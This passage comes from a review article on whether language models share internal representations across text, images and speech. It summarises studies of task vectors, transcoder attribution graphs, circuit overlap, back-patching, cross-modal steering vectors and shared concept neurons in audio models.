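The vectors sometimes worked even when the prompt already asked something about the picture, such as the colour of an umbrella. A vector from a different written instruction made the model attempt the new task in 36% of cases if the task was another question about the picture, and in 65% if it was a creative request, such as inventing a book title. Putting the same instruction at the start of the prompt as a general rule worked in only 9% and 6% of cases, respectively.

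These results all concern the operation, such as naming a capital. Luo and colleagues compared states from one middle layer of Idefics2 and found that the task vectors grouped by task, whether they came from text or images. The states at the example inputs, such as the flag and the word "Greece", grouped by whether the input was text or an image. A model could therefore use the same representation of "name the capital" for both while representing the flag and the country's name quite differently.

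### Replacing Mars with Earth

Studying the operand requires knowing how the content of a picture becomes a word. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, extended attribution graphs to Gemma-3-4B, a 34-layer model with a caption-trained image encoder. They trained a transcoder for each layer on a mixture of ordinary text, captioned pictures and questions about images. Each transcoder has about 164,000 features, of which 48 can be active on a token, and approximates only one MLP layer, unlike Anthropic's cross-layer version.

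Yang and colleagues gave the model a photograph of Mars followed by "This is the planet". In the graph, the picture activates a general visual feature for planets, which leads to more specific ones, then to a feature that responds to both the word "Mars" and the planet's appearance, and finally to the answer. Features for rockets and space shuttles also become active, although the picture shows neither. They report that features responding to both the appearance and the meaning of something appear from about layer 20, and that earlier features mostly respond to only one kind of input.

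One of the features involved in processing a picture of a sea otter also responded to pictures of sea urchins, sea slugs and sea cucumbers, which don't look alike but have "sea" in their names. The feature seems to group pictures by a word, which would be unexpected in a purely visual representation.

The researchers then suppressed the middle-layer visual features for Mars and activated those they had found with a photograph of Earth. The later features and the final answer changed to Earth. This edit resembles the one that turned "small" into "hot", but the new features came from another photograph. The result shows that researchers can change what the model takes a picture to show, but not whether features from a sentence about Earth would work as well. Wu and colleagues' colour experiment in Chameleon comes closer to testing this because they inserted directions for words into image patches,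 but those directions were output vectors rather than features recorded while the model read text. Yang and colleagues also made their edits in a version of the model with transcoders in place of its MLP layers, whereas Lindsey and colleagues checked theirs in the real model.

Yang and colleagues give conflicting accounts of their graph for a picture of a simple sum, such as "1+2", which bears on whether the calculation itself is shared with text. In the main text, they point to visual features for the result, "3", in the intermediate layers and suggest that the model calculates partly in visual terms. In the supplement, they describe a group of features for mathematical operations in the middle and upper layers and propose that these do the calculation in a form based on meaning. They acknowledge that their method struggles to separate features that carry out a calculation from features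 that represent its result, so for now the graph supports either account.

Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, studied the same model using a separate set of transcoders with about 41,000 features per layer. They traced nouns and adjectives in captions back to the image patches that influenced them. Removing the ten most influential patches made the word less likely, and the drop was larger when they chose the patches with transcoders rather than sparse autoencoders. As a control, they paired questions such as "What is 20 + 30?" with irrelevant photographs, and removing the highest-ranked patches made almost no difference. The traced routes therefore carry information from the picture, but the study doesn't compare them with the routes for the same content given as text.

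These studies rely on a few worked examples, partly because the analysis takes so much computation. Gemma-3 turns every image into 256 vectors, and Yang and colleagues needed about 20 hours on a high-end processor to interpret the roughly 1,000 features in a single graph. They also found many near-duplicate visual features, which would inflate any count of image-specific features. A cross-layer transcoder might have merged these duplicates.

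### Different components, similar functions

Comparing text and images properly requires the same problem in both forms. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, built five such tasks: counting objects, two-number arithmetic, finding the colour of an object from its position, recalling a fact about a person or landmark, and judging whether a scene is happy, sad or neutral. In the text version of the counting task, the model gets a list such as "book tree book cup" and answers how many times "tree" appears. In the image version, it gets a picture of the objects instead of the list.

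The models tested were Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B, which have separate image encoders. They did better on most of the tasks when the input was text. Gemma, for example, got 89% of the counting questions right from text and 73% from images, and Qwen got 99% and 68% on arithmetic. Pixtral counted better from images, with 66% right against 49% from text.

The researchers looked for circuits of attention heads and individual MLP neurons, each at a particular position in the prompt. They estimated how much the answer would change if a component's activity were replaced with its activity on a prompt with a different answer, and ranked the components by this effect. The circuit is the smallest set of top-ranked components that preserves at least 80% of the model's preference for the right answer when all other components' activity is replaced in this way. On average, text circuits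 contained 7% of the components and image circuits 15%.

They divided each prompt into the data (the picture or the equivalent text), the query (the written question) and the last token, where the model produces its answer. For each part, they calculated the intersection over union of the two circuits and corrected it for chance:

$$\text{corrected overlap} = \frac{\text{IoU} - \text{IoU}_{\text{random}}}{1 - \text{IoU}_{\text{random}}}$$

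The random figure is the overlap between two sets of randomly chosen components of the same sizes. If random sets would give 0.10, an overlap of 0.25 becomes (0.25 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or about 0.17.

The researchers also swapped the query components between the image and text circuits. They ran the text task with the query components found for images and the rest of the text circuit, and did the reverse for the image task.

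| Part of the prompt | Corrected overlap | Result of the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Close to 0 | No better than random components |
| Query | 12% | Little effect |
| Last token | 38% | Little effect |

The overlap for the query is low, which is surprising because the question is almost the same text in both versions. The model seems to process it with mostly different components depending on whether a picture or a list came before it. But either set works for both versions, so Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the circuits for the query and the answer are functionally equivalent but structurally different. Only the data components do something specific to text or to images.

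This finding is weaker than the language edits in one respect, because the swap never moves activity from a text prompt into an image prompt. It shows that either set of components can support the same task, but a highly redundant network might allow this even if the two sets represented the question differently.

The low overlap between components also doesn't rule out shared features, because features are directions in the residual stream and many different heads and neurons can write to the same direction. A model could process a picture of three bananas and a list of three bananas with separate components and still activate the same feature for three. Nikankin and colleagues' finding of separate components is therefore compatible with Luo and colleagues' finding that task vectors worked for both kinds of input.

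Differences in circuit size also limit the overlap. In Gemma, the counting circuit contains 5% of the components for text and 20% for images, so the two can't overlap fully even if the image circuit contains the whole text circuit. The correction for chance doesn't account for this. Size may limit the overlap less for the query alone, because many of the image circuit's extra components probably belong to the picture's tokens.

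The closest measurement for languages is Gidi and colleagues' comparison of the attention heads that handle verb endings. Maps of these heads had an average correlation of 0.59 between languages that conjugate verbs. That figure is on a different scale from the overlap between text and images, so it can't establish that languages share more components than text and images do. A direct test would be to add a French version to Nikankin and colleagues' five tasks and calculate all the overlaps in the same model.

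### Content that arrives too late

If the data components differ, the model may never convert a picture into the form it uses for text, or may do so too late for the rest of the circuit to use the result. Both failures lower accuracy on images, so accuracy alone can't distinguish them. To tell them apart, Nikankin and colleagues first compared the states at the picture's tokens with those at the tokens of the equivalent text, layer by layer. For each image token, they took the highest cosine similarity to any text token. The average rose slowly with depth and became high only after the query tokens had collected the information they use from the data.

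They then ran the model on an image, saved the states of the image's tokens at a late layer, and ran the model again with those states inserted at an earlier layer. This technique, called back-patching, makes the more text-like version of the image available at the layers where the question's tokens still take in information from it. Across the models and tasks, it raised accuracy on images by an average of 4.6 percentage points and closed about 32% of the gap between images and text. The largest gain was 17.8 points, for Pixtral on the happy, sad or neutral question. On 3,000 questions from a standard set of photographs, the three models gained 3.2, 4.0 and 4.6 points.

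The inserted states also pass through some layers twice, so the extra processing could explain the gain. As a control, Nikankin and colleagues applied back-patching to the text versions of the tasks. The gains were smaller than for the image versions in about 79% of the settings. They tried many pairs of layers and chose the best one for each model and task, which probably makes the main figures somewhat optimistic. Repeating the procedure several times generally made accuracy worse.

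Making a picture available earlier should help only if it eventually takes on a form that the question's tokens can use, so at least part of the gap is due to timing. That part may not be large, since about two-thirds of the gap remained. Factual recall improved by only 0.3 to 2.4 points, and for Qwen and Gemma the control usually did better than the real intervention on this task.

Models that process only text can also finish a step too late. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) examines questions that require two steps, such as finding the capital of the country where someone was born. The lower layers work out the country, and the upper layers use it to find the capital. If the first step finishes late, the computation may already have passed the layers that store the second fact. Feeding the later state back into earlier layers often produced the correct answer. A question about a photograph of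 a landmark adds a similar step, because the model has to identify the landmark before it can recall anything about it. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) calls this the two-hop problem.

Some errors on photographs are not two-hop failures, though. *GraphSeer* (2026) reports tests of Qwen3.5-27B on 500 questions from each of two sets. The model could name the person or thing in the picture in 35% and 47% of cases, but it answered only 6% and 11% of the questions correctly from the photograph. When the question gave the name, it still answered only 8% and 14% correctly. Because most of the errors remain when the model doesn't have to use the picture, they reflect missing knowledge or strict marking more than a problem with images.

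Information can also disappear before it reaches the language model. Yang and colleagues showed Gemma-3-4B an image of a hand with six fingers, and it counted five. In the graph, they found a direct route from the visual features of a hand to the number five, but no feature for six. The model does have features for groups of three objects. They suspect that the encoder didn't represent the sixth finger strongly enough, or that the model ignored it. If the encoder left the finger out, neither back-patching nor shared features could restore it.

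The input stage seems to end earlier for languages than for images. Qian and Scherrer studied a version of the same 34-layer Gemma and found that the content of a sentence affects the last token from layer 17, so the model must have processed the meaning of the source words by then. Yang and colleagues found joint features for images and meanings only from about layer 20. The measures are too different for the three-layer gap to mean much by itself, but the gap is consistent with the slow alignment in Nikankin and colleagues' models. The delay for images may be shorter when the content is simple, since features for small numerals were already active in the lower layers in the graph for a picture of a sum.

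The timing for text and images is more similar at the last token. Luo and colleagues applied the logit lens there while Idefics2 processed text or image examples. In both cases, the state reflected the input token for about the first half of the layers, the task for the next 40%, and the answer for the last 10%. Images and text therefore differ mainly in how long the data takes to reach a common form.

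### Models that also generate images

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, late features select whether a concept is expressed in French or English. Looking for a similar mechanism across text and images requires models that generate both. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) divides these models into three designs. Some, such as Chameleon and Liquid, use a single network to predict image codes and words one after another. Others, such as BAGEL, also use one transformer for both but produce the image by diffusion, which turns noise into an image in steps. In the rest, including Qwen-Image, a language model passes its internal states to a separate image generator, so most of the output stage for images lies outside the language model.

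Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, used three models of the single-network kind: UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, with 8, 34 and 7 billion parameters. For concepts such as emotion, they collected 100 pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept, either sentences ("a person is happy", "a person is sad") or two edited versions of one photograph. The steering vector is the average difference between the model's states for the two members of a pair:

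$$v = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right)$$

They added the vector to the states of the tokens that the model was generating, whether words or image codes. An AI judge compared the output with an unsteered one and decided which showed more of the concept. The judge agreed reasonably well with human raters (0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Recovery, their measure of transfer, is the judge's score for a vector from the other kind of input divided by its score for a vector from the same kind. A value of 1 means that the transferred vector works equally well. The table gives averages over the models and layers.

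| Concept | Text vector, image output | Image vector, text output |
|---|---|---|
| Happy or sad | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Blue or red | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Young or old | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Large or small | 1.12 | 0.32 |
| Left or right | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| All eight concepts | 1.04 | 0.68 |

A direction for size found in sentences therefore changes the size of things in pictures, but a direction found in pictures has much less effect on writing. Figures above 1 are weaker evidence of sharing than they seem, because they compare text vectors with image vectors that were sometimes poor at steering even images. In the middle layers, the image vectors scored only 0.44 in Emu3.5 and 0.43 in Liquid, against 0.83 in UniAR. The row for left and right also provides little evidence about sharing, since steering mostly failed within a single kind of input too. UniAR gives the fairest comparison. Its transferred vectors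 in the middle layers recovered 84% of the effect on images and 74% of the effect on text.

The success of these vectors is compatible with the separation that sparse autoencoders find. In UniAR's middle layers, the average state for happy images lay close to the one for sad images, and over ten times as far from the one for happy sentences. But the vector from happy to sad pointed in a similar direction for both (cosine similarity 0.47). If every image state contains the same offset $u$, subtracting one image from another removes it:

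$$(c_{\text{happy}} + u) - (c_{\text{sad}} + u) = c_{\text{happy}} - c_{\text{sad}}$$

A dictionary trained on the raw states still has to account for $u$, which can make it split a shared concept. In Emu3.5, the text and image vectors were nearly at right angles for every concept except colour, yet many still transferred, so similar directions can't be the whole explanation.

Zeng and colleagues also tried vectors for properties of language. The vector for the difference between formal and colloquial sentences produced pictures with more formal clothing. The vector for the difference between English sentences and their French translations, which have the same meaning, added mansard roofs and Art Nouveau posters, and turned any writing in the pictures into made-up words that looked French. So a vector that a researcher might use to switch this model's output language to French also carries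 associations with France.

The evidence for an output stage is mixed. Text vectors worked best on images in the middle layers of all three models, which fits the account of how languages share features. Image vectors worked best on text in the early layers of UniAR but in the late layers of Emu3.5 and Liquid, which doesn't fit it. The main comparison also covers only layer ranges at about a quarter, half and three-quarters of each model's depth. In UniAR, the last range ends at layer 28 of 36, before the final layers, where sharing between languages falls most clearly.

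Other studies of such models have found less transfer between text and images, according to Zeng and colleagues. Wang and Li (2026) could steer images with text vectors but had little success in the other direction, mostly in BAGEL, which has separate parameters for generating text and images. Gao and colleagues (2026) changed facts a model had learned as text, but most of the changes didn't appear in the images it generated. A steering vector changes a broad property such as mood, so it could transfer even where particular facts don't.

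A language model reads and writes French using the same tokens. Image models increasingly use different representations for recognising and generating images, because recognition depends on a picture's meaning and generation requires visual detail. *What Generation Knows* (2026) describes a shift towards giving each task its own image encoder. *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) shows that when one network handled text, image recognition and image generation, joint training improved recognition but made generation worse. In a design with separate parameters for different kinds of input, joint training improved generation but made recognition worse.

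Researchers have also begun to trace features in image generation. *DifFRACT* (2026) adapts transcoders and attribution graphs to FLUX.1 [schnell], a diffusion model. But FLUX produces only images, so its graphs can't show whether a model uses the same features to draw an elephant and to write the word "elephant".

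## Speech and other sounds

Unlike a photograph, a recorded sentence can be put into text word for word. The transcript matches the recording at least as closely as a French translation matches an English paragraph, so if a model represents the two differently, an imprecise description can't be the reason. But the recording reaches the model as a different kind of signal. Gemma-4 12B uses 25 vectors for each second of audio, which spreads a typical English word over roughly ten vectors. The recording also carries a voice, a mood and an accent that the transcript leaves out.

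### Encoders and audio tokens

Many speech models are text models with an audio encoder attached. *DeSTA2.5-Audio* (2025) describes a model whose developers froze both the encoder and the language model and trained only the adapter between them. Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3 have the same parts, but their developers also trained the language model on audio. The encoder often comes from a speech recogniser such as OpenAI's Whisper, which learned by producing transcripts, much as CLIP learned from captions.

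Other developers convert sound into codes from a fixed list and train one network on codes and words together. The model in *MiMo-Audio* (2025) reads sequences of text tokens and groups of audio codes and predicts whichever comes next, so it can both write and speak. The codes often come from networks trained without transcripts. In those cases, a match between sound and text is better evidence that the language model itself learned the connection, as with images that don't pass through CLIP.

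### The transcript in the middle layers

Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026), in *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, studied models trained on sequences that switch between text and speech units. A training example might begin in text with "the monkey climbed", continue in speech units and return to text for "tree". The models learn only to predict the next token, without any training in transcription.

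These speech models have both words and speech units in their vocabulary, so the logit lens can return either, whereas for photographs in LLaVA it could return only text. In a model built on Llama 3.2 3B, the lens returned mostly speech units for spoken input in layers 0–2, mostly text in layers 2–25 and mostly speech units again in layers 26–28. For written input, it returned text throughout. The vocabulary has many more text tokens than speech units, which could skew the totals toward text, but the pattern was the same when only the 200 most probable tokens were counted.

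They then checked whether the text matched the spoken words, using 282 short synthesised prompts such as "The capital of France is". For 62% of the spoken words, the written word appeared among the lens's top ten tokens at some layer and some point in the word. This measure is lenient, but random words of similar frequency scored much lower. On 2,100 recordings of natural speech from seven collections, the figure was 72%. A trained probe found the word in nearly 90% of cases on both sets.

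The readouts often followed the sound as it arrived. "Kingdom" first appeared as "king" and "Pakistan" as "pack", and the model sometimes ended up with a wrong word that sounded similar, such as "line" for "lime". So these layers do something like what the early layers do when they assemble Arabic words from fragments, except that here the fragments are sounds.

Sternberg and colleagues also trained their own versions of the 3B model to find out what the effect depends on.

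| Starting point | Training data | Spoken words recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Text model | One-third interleaved | 49% |
| Text model | Two-thirds interleaved | 49% |
| Text model | Five-sixths interleaved | 3% |
| Text model | Speech and text, never mixed in a sequence | 4% |
| Text model | Speech only | 0.2% |
| Random | One-third interleaved | 2% |
| Random | Speech and text, never mixed in a sequence | 6% |

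The models needed sequences that cross between speech and text, as well as earlier training on text. Putting both into one network was not enough. Similarly, a model trained on two equal clones of English treated them as unrelated languages. The collapse at five-sixths is harder to explain, but Sternberg and colleagues suggest that such a model gets too little pure speech or pure text. A low figure doesn't prove that speech and text share nothing, since BLOOM shared meanings across languages even though the lens couldn't read its middle layers.

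The dependence on text training fits the idea that the dominant kind of training data anchors the shared space. But Sternberg and colleagues never edited the hidden transcript to see whether the answer changed. Models with more recoverable words more often preferred a true spoken fact to a false one (a rank correlation of 0.70), but the researchers treat this only as an association.

### Similar states, different answers

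If the middle layers hold a version of the transcript, a model should answer spoken questions as accurately as written ones. Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, tested this on four models with audio encoders. They gave each model the same questions as text and as synthesised speech, matched the speech vectors to the text tokens in order, and used CKA to compare the two sets of states.

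In Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, the early speech layers resembled no text layer, but similarity rose in a broad band in the middle of the 28 layers. Each speech layer in this band resembled about six text layers almost equally well, so speech layers can be matched to text layers only approximately. The researchers also ran the shuffled control that CKA needs, scrambling the text positions. The rise in the middle layers was 0.09 to 0.13 greater than in this control, so the network's width can't account for it.

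The table shows the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, when the question is spoken. SpeechMMLU consists of knowledge questions, and BBH consists of reasoning puzzles.

| Model | Match in the middle layers | Loss on SpeechMMLU | Loss on BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Clear | 3.3 | 12.8 |
| MiniCPM-o | Clear | 7.0 | 7.7 |
| LLaMA-Omni | Broad, less tied to particular layers | about 59 | about 12 |
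| Qwen2-Audio | No clear band | 43 | 2.2 |

A clear match goes with a small loss of accuracy on knowledge questions but not on puzzles, where the model with no clear match loses least. A small loss may also mean that a model does badly on both the text and speech versions. Most of Qwen2.5-Omni's loss on BBH comes from puzzles about who is lying in a chain of statements, where its accuracy falls from 90% on text to 52% on speech. The model may represent each spoken word well enough but fail to track how the words fit together.

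Hsu and colleagues locate the difference in the last six layers. They measured how strongly the model preferred the right answer to its closest competitor. On questions the model got right from text but not from speech, this margin was larger for text in those layers. They acknowledge that sorting questions by outcome makes this result almost inevitable. When they sharpened the late layers' attention to the speech, the model preferred one answer more strongly, but not necessarily the right one.

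Qwen2.5-Omni got 178 BBH questions right from text but wrong from speech. Two cruder changes did correct some of these errors: playing the recordings 1.2 times faster fixed 61, and trimming silences fixed 68. Overall accuracy rose by only about two points, so the changes must also have made some correct answers wrong. Still, part of the gap between text and speech seems to come from speech spreading a few words over many tokens.

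*Which Speech Representation Better Matches Text-Native Reasoning?* (2026) provides some causal evidence that the middle layers matter. Its training experiment added a loss that pulls a speech model's states towards those of a frozen text model reading the transcript. Using the text model's middle layer as the target improved performance by 7.4 points, compared with 4.4 for a layer three-quarters of the way through and 1.7 for one a quarter of the way through. Matching the input vectors lowered performance by 1.6 points.

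### Features for a word both spoken and written

Only one of the studies here applies a sparse autoencoder to a model that handles the same words as both text and speech. *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines a model that reads text and produces speech, and sorts its features into text, audio and mixed features. Many features in the early and middle layers were mixed, whereas audio features dominated layers 16–20. At layer 20, a smaller set of mixed features linked the same word, or something like a phoneme, in text and speech.

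The mixed features are also the hardest to interpret. The researchers tested how well a feature's label predicted which new examples would activate it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Text features scored 0.92, audio features 0.65 and mixed features 0.56. Many mixed features may respond to unrelated things in text and speech, as most of the mixed entries in Qwen2.5-VL did in text and images. The researchers don't report what fraction of features mean the same thing in both forms, so there is still no equivalent of Anthropic's measurement of feature overlap between translations.

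Other dictionaries cover only audio. *AudioSAE* (2026) decomposes the audio encoders of Whisper and HuBERT. *AR&D* (2026) names the features of an audio language model by summarising captions of the clips that activate them. Neither paper shows whether its features also respond to text.

Individual neurons have received more attention, though for a different property. *Generation-Step-Aware Framework for Cross-Modal Representation and Control in Multilingual Speech–Text Models* (Nakai, Suresh and Demberg, 2026) looked for neurons that identify the input language. It used five languages, with 1,000 synthesised recordings in each, and selected the 1,000 most selective neurons per language separately for speech and for text. In Qwen2-Audio, 45–47% of the neurons selected for one modality were also selected for the other, compared with about 15% for random neurons.

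In SeamlessM4T, a translation model with separate speech and text encoders and a shared text decoder, only 5–7% of language-specific neurons were common to speech and text, which is less than expected by chance. The model seems to use largely separate neurons to identify spoken French and written French. But these neurons identify the language, so the result doesn't rule out shared features for meaning. None of these studies measures how sharing changes with the size of a speech model.

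### Carrying an intervention from text to speech

*Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. The researchers studied Qwen2.5-Omni, Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio on four tasks with 500 recordings each: emotion, speaker gender, spoken language and animal sounds. For each label, they found the MLP neurons most distinctive of it in audio (such as angry voices) and in text (such as "The speaker feels angry"), and counted the neurons on both lists as shared. Audio and text with the same label shared significantly more neurons than audio and text with different labels in all nine cases the researchers could test.

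To steer the model, they changed each shared neuron $i$ while it listened to a recording:

$$\tilde{h}_i = h_i + \lambda\left(\mu_i^{\text{target}} - \mu_i^{\text{actual}}\right)$$

Here $\mu_i^{\text{target}}$ and $\mu_i^{\text{actual}}$ are the neuron's average activity on written descriptions of the new label and of the recording's own label. When steered strongly enough towards "happy", Qwen2.5-Omni labelled every silent recording happy, compared with 20% without steering. In 42 of 72 cases across all labels and models, the shared neurons raised the rate of the new answer significantly more than five random sets did.

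The random sets are a weak control, though, because random neurons hardly move. The formula moves each neuron in proportion to how much its activity differs between the two labels, and the researchers chose the shared neurons because that difference is large. Neurons distinctive of the text label but not of the recording would be a fairer comparison. The researchers also used the recordings to choose the neurons, so only the direction of the push came from text. And because the questions offered "happy" as an option, the push may have made the model more likely to choose that word without changing how it interpreted the recording. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by asking whether the animal was a mammal.

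Switching neurons off gives stronger evidence. In Qwen2.5-Omni, removing about 1,600 shared emotion neurons, or 0.3% of the total, cut accuracy on emotion by more than a tenth. Accuracy on the other tasks fell that far only after the researchers removed about 72,000. In ten of the twelve combinations of model and task, the task whose neurons were targeted failed first. Descriptions that used synonyms such as "furious" selected mostly the same neurons, so these neurons don't just respond to the word "angry".

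Both exceptions are in DeSTA2.5-Audio, where steering also worked for only 7 of 24 labels. This is surprising because the model's text component is frozen, so it must process audio with mechanisms it learned from text. Lin and colleagues point out that the model also receives a Whisper transcript whenever someone speaks, which reveals the language regardless of any change to the neurons. The transcript can't explain the results on animal sounds, which almost never come with one.

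One study has tested transfer from speech to text. Nakai and colleagues found neurons in SeamlessM4T that control the output language during speech recognition, then set them to their typical values while the model repeated written sentences. This changed the script of the written output 36% as strongly as in speech recognition for neurons identified at the sixth decoding step, and 49% as strongly for those identified at the eleventh. The measure distinguishes only Latin letters from Chinese and Japanese characters.

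None of these experiments repeats the "small"-to-"hot" edit with speech, which would mean recording a concept from a written sentence and inserting it in place of a spoken word.

### Does a speech model transcribe first?

Instead of using a speech model, a developer can also give Whisper's transcript to a text model, a setup called a cascade. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) asks whether speech models are cascades internally. If they are, a speech model and a cascade built on the same text model should give the same answers, including wrong ones.

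Ultravox, which is built on Llama 3.1 8B, behaved much like its cascade, which transcribes the speech and then gives the text to a language model. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.93 for sorting news by topic, 0.78 for common-sense questions and 0.75 for sentiment. When both got a news topic wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time, against 33% by chance. In 81% of those shared errors the transcription was correct, so the mistake came from the text model. Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its own cascade, at 0.54 to 0.85.

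Billa then looked for the transcript inside Ultravox. The logit lens showed almost nothing until the second half of the network, and at the last layer about a third of its tokens were in the transcript. He passed this garbled text to a separate copy of Llama. On news topics, the copy agreed with Ultravox as well as the proper cascade did (0.94), since a few words like "football" are enough to identify the topic. On sentiment and common-sense questions, agreement fell to 0.14 and 0.25, although Ultravox itself answered 84% and 67% correctly. Its states must therefore contain much more about the sentence than the lens shows.

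The last experiment erased the directions that predict the transcript's first word, at nine layers at once. Accuracy fell to almost zero on every task in both models, while erasing the same number of random directions lowered Ultravox's accuracy on news topics by only four points. Billa concludes that the models depend causally on text representations. But guessing would score 50% on a two-way sentiment test, so a score near zero means that the models had stopped giving usable answers. The erasure also applied while the models were writing their answers, and a text-only model would probably fail the same way. The experiment shows that a speech model needs its word-related directions to work, but not that it works by transcribing speech.

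Results for Qwen2.5-Omni are also evidence against a literal cascade. Hsu and colleagues found that a Whisper-style pipeline scored 7.5 points higher than direct speech input on BBH but 11 points lower on SpeechMMLU. A model that transcribed internally should score about the same as the pipeline on both. Some of the difference may come from how the transcripts laid out the answer options. Noise also affected the two designs differently. Under loud background chatter, Billa's main cascade lost at most 4.2 points, while the speech models lost between 3.9 and 12.7 on sentiment and common-sense questions.

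### Tone, speaker and emotion

*ALAS* (2025), which proposes a score for how closely a model's audio states match the transcript, notes that recognising emotion requires cues the transcript leaves out. Audio encoders keep these cues. In *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026), a probe trained to distinguish seven speaking styles reached 82–85% accuracy in the late layers of several models' audio encoders, compared with 14% by chance.

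The cues seem to fade inside the language model. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) reports that probes for such cues worked best in the first seven layers (0–6) of Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio. Billa's probes still recovered loudness almost fully at the end of Qwen2-Audio, but the share of pitch variation they explained fell from 63% to 48%.

The models don't always use the information they retain. On 2,610 lines from the television series *Friends*, Qwen2.5-7B identified the emotion from a transcript in 52% of cases, while Ultravox identified it in 40% and Qwen2-Audio in 44% from the audio. By contrast, Hsu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34 points higher with audio than with text alone on 2,420 questions where stress, pauses or mood can matter, though part of the gap came from how it formatted its answers.

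The shared neurons for "angry" and "happy" suggest how tone fits into the account. A transcript leaves out an angry tone, but text can describe it, as a caption describes a photograph. Lin and colleagues found these neurons mostly in later layers, although the probes detect tone best in the earliest ones. Perhaps the early layers represent the sound of the voice and the later layers represent its tone as a concept that a text model already has. Both studies used Qwen2.5-Omni, so researchers could check this by following one recording through all 28 layers.

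### Sounds without words

A dog's bark, too, can only be described. The evidence for such sounds comes from Wu and colleagues' test of the semantic hub in SALMONN and Lin and colleagues' study of nine animals. In the second study, steering towards another animal worked in 12 of 27 cases, compared with 30 of 45 for emotion, gender and language together. Switching off about 1,700 shared neurons in Qwen2.5-Omni, or 1,000 in Audio Flamingo 3, damaged recognition of animals long before it affected the other tasks.

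So the mechanism for hearing a rooster partly overlaps with the mechanism for reading the word "rooster". Animals are an easy case because each has a common name and a distinctive call. Neither study counts shared features with a sparse dictionary or tests interventions on sounds that are harder to name, such as a passage of music or a faulty engine.

### Models that speak

A model that produces speech needs late layers that turn concepts back into sound, and the account from languages predicts that sharing should fall in those layers. Sternberg and colleagues' model fits this prediction, since the lens reading returns to speech units in layers 26–28. Some return was inevitable because the lens at the last layer gives the model's output, but it is informative that the text reading lasts until layer 25. For one passage in *MOSS-Speech* (2025), the similarity between speech and text first appears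 at layer 7, is clear by layer 11 and drops sharply at layer 27.

The text-to-speech model shows the opposite pattern. Its audio features are most common in layers 16–20, and its final state consists mostly of text features, even though its next output is sound. This could reflect how the researchers sorted features or how the model is built, and one dictionary study can't separate the two.

The studies above all read information from a model's internal representations. Lindsey and colleagues went further and changed the language of Claude's answer by swapping language features. The equivalent experiment for speech would make a model speak an answer it was about to write, which none of the studies above attempts.
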